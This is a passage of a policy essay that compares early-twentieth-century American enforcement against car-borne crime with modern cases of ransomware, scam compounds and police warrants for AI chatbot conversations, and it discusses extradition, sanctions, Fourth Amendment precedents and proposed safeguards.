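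Lytvynenko's case took 38 months from arrest to sentencing. In 1933, George "Machine Gun" Kelly received a life sentence 16 days after his arrest. Part of the difference is that defendants now have more rights, and a hacking case has more evidence to go through than a kidnapping. But Lytvynenko spent most of the 38 months waiting for extradition, which Kelly did not face because his crime was federal. If the American prison service credits Lytvynenko for the time since his arrest, as it normally would, he had already served more than three of his four years when he was sentenced.

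AI played no part in the case that prosecutors described, but a hacker who used AI agents would face the same procedure. The court in Dublin would take just as long, even though AI speeds up the crime.

The United States could have Lytvynenko extradited because he had left Ukraine, whose constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. If he had stayed, only Ukraine could have tried him. American prosecutors indicted four other alleged members of Conti, all Russian, in 2023, and the United States and Britain placed them under sanctions that September. CyberScoop's report on Lytvynenko's sentence mentions their indictment but no arrest.

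### Criminals whom nobody will hand over

Russia's constitution forbids extraditing citizens too. Russia could prosecute hackers itself, and has occasionally done so. In January 2022 Russian police arrested members of REvil, another ransomware group, and said the arrests were made at the request of the United States. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and co-operation largely ended. A Russian court did eventually sentence four of the men to between four and a half and six years. Whether a government shelters offenders in this way depends on politics, and it can stop doing so when it wants something in return.

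An indictment can still confine a hacker to his own country, because he risks arrest if he travels. Vladimir Dunaev, a Russian who worked on the Trickbot malware, was stranded in South Korea during the pandemic. South Korea extradited him in 2021, and an American judge later sentenced him to more than five years in prison. But a convicted hacker may not serve his full sentence. Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit card numbers, received 27 years in 2017, and the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

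Governments use sanctions against people they cannot arrest. When the US Treasury puts someone on its sanctions list, Americans may not do business with him, and any property of his that comes under American control is frozen. The main effect on a ransomware gang is that an American company may be breaking the law if it pays the ransom.

The US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian hacking group, in December 2019. Firms that negotiated ransoms for victims became unwilling to pay the group, so it kept renaming its ransomware. In 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that hackers linked to Evil Corp had begun to use another gang's software, which hid who they were. The sanctions worked as long as victims could tell whom they were paying, so a new name helped the group evade them, much as a new licence plate helped a car thief avoid being identified. AI makes the disguise easier, because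 it can quickly rewrite a program that investigators have learned to recognise.

### Pressure on the countries that host scam centres

Scam compounds are easier to pressure than hackers, because they need buildings, electricity and the tolerance of whoever controls the land. In 2023 China issued warrants for the leaders of families that ran compounds in northern Myanmar, and by the end of the year authorities and armed groups there had handed over about 41,000 fraud suspects. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, internet connections and fuel to several towns on its border with Myanmar, and militias then released about 7,000 people from the compounds. Both numbers are far larger than any extradition treaty has produced. The method is not admirable, since it relied on neighbouring countries that could do serious damage and on armed groups that had few courts to slow them down.

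Where the United States has less influence, it relies more on financial pressure. In October 2025 it joined Britain in sanctioning the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and prosecutors in Brooklyn sought the forfeiture of $15 billion in bitcoin from its chairman, Chen Zhi. Britain froze his London properties, and Singapore seized assets worth more than S$150 million. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 but sent him to China, where he was born. American pressure had helped make him a liability to Cambodia, but the United States did not get custody of him.

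The pressure has hurt individual gangs, but an effect on the number of victims is harder to find. Americans' reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by about a quarter in 2025, from $5.8 billion in 2024. Most of the American measures came late in 2025, so the figures for 2026 will be a fairer test.

When one country cracks down on a crime, offenders can also turn to another country's citizens. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in 2025 that China had focused its enforcement on scam compounds that targeted Chinese people, and that gangs had responded by targeting Americans. Car thieves had similarly turned to states without title laws. AI translation makes it easier for gangs to switch to victims who speak another language.

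## What wider police powers cost

Many measures against car-borne crime gave police and prosecutors new powers. Officials soon used some of these powers against people Congress did not have in mind, and did not use others when they might have saved lives. Each power had reasonable arguments behind it, and people have since made several of the same arguments about AI.

### Searching a moving car

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search someone's property, and a judge can issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime there. The Supreme Court made an exception to the warrant requirement for cars in *Carroll v. United States* (1925), a week before it decided *Brooks*.

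In September 1921 a federal Prohibition agent in Grand Rapids, Michigan, posed as a buyer. George Carroll, John Kiro and a third man agreed to sell him three cases of whisky at $130 each, but never delivered. The agents remembered their Oldsmobile. A week later they saw it heading towards Detroit, a centre of liquor smuggling from Canada, and lost it halfway. In December they saw it heading towards Grand Rapids, stopped it without a warrant, and found 68 bottles of whisky and gin behind the upholstery.

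Chief Justice Taft upheld the search. A 1789 law had let customs officers search a ship on reasonable suspicion but required a warrant for a house, and the Congress that passed it also proposed the Fourth Amendment. Taft concluded that the Amendment had always made an exception for things that could leave before a warrant arrived. A car could leave the "locality or jurisdiction" where officers had to apply for one, much the same problem St. Louis detectives had at the bridge. But he said it would be intolerable to stop every car on the chance of finding liquor. Officers needed probable cause, and had to get a warrant where practicable.

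Justice James McReynolds dissented, joined by George Sutherland. A first liquor offence was only a misdemeanour, and under a long-standing rule officers needed a warrant to arrest someone for a misdemeanour they had not seen. McReynolds found nothing in the Prohibition law that changed this, and thought the agents had acted on "mere suspicion". Taft replied that the right to search depended on what officers had reason to believe was in the car, whether or not they could already arrest the driver. An Oxford University Press casebook notes that the dissenters were the Court's most conservative justices, so the Court did not split as a modern reader might expect.

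The agents' evidence was thinner than Taft made it sound, since they had never bought liquor from the two men or seen any in the car. Even so, an offer to sell whiskey, followed by two sightings on the smugglers' road, was a fair basis for a search. The greater harm came later, when the Court kept the exception but dropped the reason for it. In 1970 it let police search a car they had already taken to the station, where nobody could drive it away. In 1996 it said officers did not have to show any urgency.

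An officer with probable cause can now search the whole car, including a locked boot, according to the textbook chapter *The Automobile Exception*. The rule also covers motor homes on the highway. But police need a warrant to enter a home or the area attached to it to reach a car parked there, according to FindLaw's *Vehicle Searches Under the Fourth Amendment*.

### Affairs, a boxer and joyriders

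Campaigners had wanted the Mann Act to stop forced prostitution, but its phrase "immoral purpose" covered much more. In 1913 Farley Caminetti and Maury Diggs, two married men from Sacramento, took two young women by train to Reno, Nevada, for an affair. Nobody had forced or paid the women. A federal court sentenced Caminetti to 18 months, and in 1917 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions five to three, holding that an affair was plainly immoral. Justice Joseph McKenna, dissenting, thought Congress had meant only commercial vice, and warned that such a broad law would help blackmailers.

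Prosecutors could also pick a target first and look for a journey afterwards. Jack Johnson was the first Black heavyweight boxing champion, and his relationships with white women enraged many white Americans. In 1912 federal agents tried to build a case around his relationship with Lucille Cameron, but she refused to help them and married him. They then found Belle Schreiber, a former companion whose fare to Chicago he had paid in 1910. An all-white jury convicted him in 1913, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day. Johnson fled abroad, returned in 1920 and served the sentence. President Trump pardoned him in 2018.

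Prosecutors also used the Act to convict real traffickers, and its defenders could say that a narrower law would have let pimps escape conviction by claiming to be lovers. Requiring proof of force or payment would have made some trafficking cases harder to win, but it would also have kept Caminetti and Johnson out of federal prison. Congress did not replace "immoral purpose" until 1986, when it limited the Act to sexual activity that was itself a crime.

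The Dyer Act reached beyond its purpose even though its wording was not vague. Its sponsors had talked about professional thieves, but a boy who took a neighbour's car and drove it over a state line for the weekend committed the same crime as the Detroit gang that shipped Cadillacs to Norway. By the 1950s, most of the people police arrested for car theft were under 18. Interstate cases must have included more professionals than local ones, but car theft was still the most common offence among juveniles in federal custody.

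A 1950 law meant to rehabilitate young offenders let federal judges commit those who broke the Dyer Act for up to six years, though the Act's maximum sentence for adults was five. In 1957 the Supreme Court extended the Act to a man who had borrowed a car in South Carolina with the owner's permission and then sold it in Baltimore. Felix Frankfurter, who had opposed the federal kidnapping law 25 years earlier, was by then a justice and dissented.

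Federal prosecution did have advantages for a boy found three states from home, since neither his home state nor the state where he was found might want to pay for his case or his return. Around 1970 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to concentrate on theft rings and leave most single thefts to the states. This change took half a century, probably in part because Hoover took totals of convictions and recovered cars to Congress, and a joyrider added one to each, just as a professional thief did.

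These cases also strained the courts. According to Conley, one historian found that Prohibition, on top of the Mann, Dyer and narcotics laws, pushed courts into plea bargaining and tripled the number of prisoners in ten years. Liquor cases accounted for much of this.

### The mobs that the war on crime left out

Leonidas Dyer also sponsored a bill to make lynching a federal crime. The House passed it in January 1922, but southern senators blocked it with a filibuster. In November 1933 a mob in San José broke into the jail and hanged the two men accused of killing Brooke Hart, and the governor of California praised the lynching. The Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama that kept the best-known count, recorded 28 lynchings that year, 24 of them of Black people. The total was about twice the number of interstate kidnappings that federal agents were investigating.

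In May 1934 Congress widened the Kidnapping Act from abductions for "ransom or reward" by adding the words "or otherwise". The amended law seemed to fit a lynching that October closely. A mob took Claude Neal, a Black farmworker accused of murder, from a jail in Alabama, carried him into Florida, and tortured and killed him. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) asked the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department declined because the mob had not wanted ransom or reward. In 1936 government lawyers persuaded the Supreme Court that "or otherwise" covered a man who had carried two Texas policemen into Oklahoma to avoid arrest.

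Six weeks after Neal's death, 600 delegates met in Washington for Cummings's crime conference. Outside, Black protesters stood motionless with ropes around their necks to ask for a resolution against lynching, Time reported. The resolutions it listed covered subjects such as police training, parole and "unduly dramatic" crime stories, and did not mention lynching.

Cummings had a legal excuse for leaving lynching out of the war on crime. Most mobs never crossed a state line, and the Supreme Court had long restricted the power of Congress over private violence. But his lawyers had found ways round similar limits for bank robbery and machine guns. The stronger reason was political. Roosevelt denounced lynching in public but needed southern Democrats to pass the rest of his programme. Gregory argues that the war on crime helped to hold white southerners, Black voters and organised labour in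 one coalition. Leaving out lynching, the crime on which white southerners and Black voters most disagreed, made this easier. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

### What the Bureau's reputation protected

The campaign also made the Bureau famous. In December 1934 Time published a "score to date" that listed 20-odd gangsters killed alongside the kidnappers convicted, as if killings and convictions were equal successes.

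In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Stone instructed the Bureau to investigate only breaches of federal law and leave people's opinions alone, but this limit was not written into statute. In 1936 Roosevelt privately asked Hoover for intelligence on communists and fascists, and the Bureau returned to political work. Between 1956 and 1971 it ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt political groups, beginning with the Communist Party and later including civil rights and anti-war organisations. In 1964 it sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from hidden microphones in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

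The public learned of COINTELPRO because burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971. A Senate committee later counted more than 2,000 operations. Fear of communism explains much of the spying on Americans by the FBI, the CIA and the Army. The fame that Hoover won in the 1930s was not the main cause, since the CIA and the Army spied without it. But his standing helps explain why Congress took so long to investigate. He was still director when he died in 1972, after 48 years in the job.

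### What people tell a chatbot

Conversations with AI systems now give police a kind of evidence that Hoover's agents could only have got with a hidden microphone. People ask these systems for advice about their plans, marriages and legal troubles. Pfefferkorn (2026) adds in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that some have become very attached to them as companions.

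Investigators have used such conversations in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). They could be the best evidence in AI-assisted fraud cases, because the offender's instructions to the AI may show intent.

Defendants have mostly lost their challenges so far. In February 2026 a New York judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect about 31 documents recording conversations between Claude and Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner had used Claude to work out his defence after learning he was under investigation, and agents found the documents when they searched his home. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy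 policy let the company pass users' data to the authorities. He suggested the outcome might differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

*Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images* (Clough, 2026) reports that in April a California judge refused to exclude ChatGPT pictures of a burning city, which police had found on the phone of the man accused of starting the Palisades fire. In June a New York judge declined to cancel a warrant for a fraud defendant's ChatGPT records, but left the defendant free to argue later that particular items were privileged.

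Investigators had a warrant in all three cases, so none of the rulings settled whether they needed one. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional right to privacy in records they had given the bank. Some judges would treat conversations with an AI the same way, and Rakoff cited another court's view that users disclose them voluntarily.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a different view of phone data in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained Google's location records for phones near the bank. The Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though the records covered only two hours and a company held them. It compared the records to a personal journal and said people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone. The dissenters thought that two hours of movements were too little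 to count and that the suspect had agreed to share the data.

Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) concede in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that *Chatrie* is about location, but argue that courts should combine it with a 2010 appeals court ruling that police need a warrant to read emails held by a provider. This seems right, since a conversation with a chatbot is much more like an email than a cheque. But a warrant requirement would not have helped Heppner, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer and asks an AI about the charges against him may be creating evidence that prosecutors can use.

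### Searching everyone to find one person

The police in *Chatrie* had no suspect, so they used a warrant to ask Google about everyone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 people, then longer records for nine and the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the officers had first asked for the fuller data on all 19, and settled for fewer only because Google insisted. For three of the nine, the records showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. Google received 982 warrants of this kind in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

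Police can search AI conversations the same way. In 2025 a suspect in a child exploitation case told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Federal agents got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that prompt. The Congressional Research Service calls it perhaps the first "reverse" warrant for a chatbot, while Suarez and Mieczkowski call it an ordinary demand about one suspect. In effect it was closer to an ordinary demand, because the agents had exact wording that few other people could have used.

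A warrant for everyone who asked an AI to write a message from a bank's fraud department might identify a few scammers, along with many bank employees, teachers and people who wanted to know what a scam looks like. Stanford CIS (2025) calls reverse warrants inherently overbroad for this reason. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court left the appeal court to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid.

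AI is also changing how police use licence plates. Cameras now read plates automatically, and one company lets police search its pictures with phrases such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". Courts have generally allowed this because a plate is on public view. But several judges have warned that a network that followed a driver everywhere could be unconstitutional. In 2021 a federal appeal court ruled that Baltimore police needed a warrant to film much of the city from aircraft for 12 hours a day, though the flights had already ended.

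### Whether data can wait for a warrant

Electronic evidence can disappear faster than the car in *Carroll v. United States* could have been driven away. This raises the question of whether police should be able to seize it first and justify the seizure afterwards.

*Riley v. California* (2014) began when San Diego police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags. After arresting him, they looked through his phone and found pictures that linked him to a shooting. Officers may normally search what an arrested person is carrying, but the Supreme Court required a warrant for the phone because it held so much private information about him. California had warned that an accomplice might erase the phone remotely, and the Court replied that officers could switch it off or put it in a bag that blocks radio signals while they applied for a warrant.

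An AI developer's records are even easier to preserve. Under a 1986 law, police can require a provider to keep a copy of an account's data for 90 days, and can renew the request, without a judge's approval. The company holds the copy, and police do not see it until they have legal authority. In 1921, police could not preserve the evidence in a car this way without stopping it and detaining the driver. Once the copy exists, getting a warrant is practicable, so Taft's rule requires police to get one.

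In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected another argument, that police needed no warrant because a company held the data. The government had obtained records of which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used, under a court order that required less than probable cause. The Court held that the government needed a warrant, but kept an exception for emergencies such as child abductions and bomb threats, which *Chatrie* preserved. A fraud still in progress would seldom qualify, since police can usually warn the victim without reading the offender's conversations.

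*Carroll* is a better precedent for stopping stolen money. Taft quoted an 1886 decision that distinguished a search for stolen or smuggled goods from a search of someone's private papers. Money taken by fraud belongs to the victim, can leave the country in minutes, and reveals little about its holder's private life. These are good reasons to let banks freeze it quickly, with a prompt hearing for account holders who say it is theirs.

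### Police powers by treaty

Human-rights groups make a related objection to the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The treaty covers hacking and fraud, but it would also require members to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison. In some countries, such crimes include criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. Members would have to give their authorities the power to intercept communications and to make companies keep the interception secret. Groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that a government could use the treaty to pursue a journalist who had fled abroad.

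Defenders reply that the convention protects rights more explicitly than earlier UN crime treaties. It says nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights, and a member can refuse to help if it has strong grounds to think a request is meant to punish someone for their politics, religion, race or sex. In August 2024 Iran forced votes on removing some of these clauses and lost heavily. Repressive governments already ask one another for help, and a treaty at least gives other governments written grounds for refusing.

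The UN cybercrime convention lets governments refuse requests for evidence, but this protects people only when a government wants to refuse. An American governor could once protect a Black fugitive from a chain gang by refusing extradition, but only if he chose to. Two governments that both jail dissidents are unlikely to refuse each other's requests. The United States has not signed the convention, so other governments gain no new right to US help in obtaining conversations held by American AI companies. If it joined, it could still require foreign police to show probable cause before they get the contents, as it does now.

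### Safeguards to build in now

The courts of the 1930s kept some protections. At the 1934 conference Ferdinand Pecora, a prosecutor known for investigating Wall Street, proposed letting juries convict by majority vote and ending the right not to incriminate oneself. Neither proposal became federal law. The main thing missing in this period was a check on how officials used their powers.

One remedy is to write the limits into the statute. Stone's ban on political investigations lasted only until a president wanted them, and the policy on joyriders came from the Justice Department, which could have adopted it decades earlier. If Congress makes it a crime to release an AI agent recklessly, for example, it could explicitly exempt properly monitored safety tests instead of relying on prosecutors not to charge the testers. It could also make the law expire after a few years, so that anyone who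 wanted to renew it would have to show whom it had convicted.

Another safeguard is to publish how the police use these powers. Since 1968 federal law has required an annual public report on wiretaps that lists the crimes involved and the resulting arrests and convictions. Nothing comparable covers warrants for AI conversations, and the available figures come from the companies. A similar report would show whether police were using the power to catch large frauds or mostly petty offenders, the modern equivalent of joyriders. It should count reverse warrants separately and include the number of uninvolved people whose data the police received.

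Jackson's opinion in *Chatrie* points to the main safeguard for reverse warrants, which is to make officers return to the judge each time they want more data or a name. Returning to the judge would slow an investigation by days, which matters little when the bank robbery happened weeks earlier. Requiring police to delete the records of everyone they rule out would also help.

These rules would restrict the police more than the companies. An AI developer that reads its users' conversations on its own initiative does not need a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If Congress required developers to report suspected fraud, it would therefore have to specify how certain they must be before reporting a user and how the user could challenge a mistake.

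The surest way to protect privacy is to store less data. In July 2025 Google moved its location records on to users' own phones, and says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. The drawback is that police can no longer identify bank robbers that way. The same choice applies to AI conversations, but offenders who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no records with a developer. A law requiring developers to keep conversations for a long time would therefore mostly preserve those of people who saw no reason to hide them.
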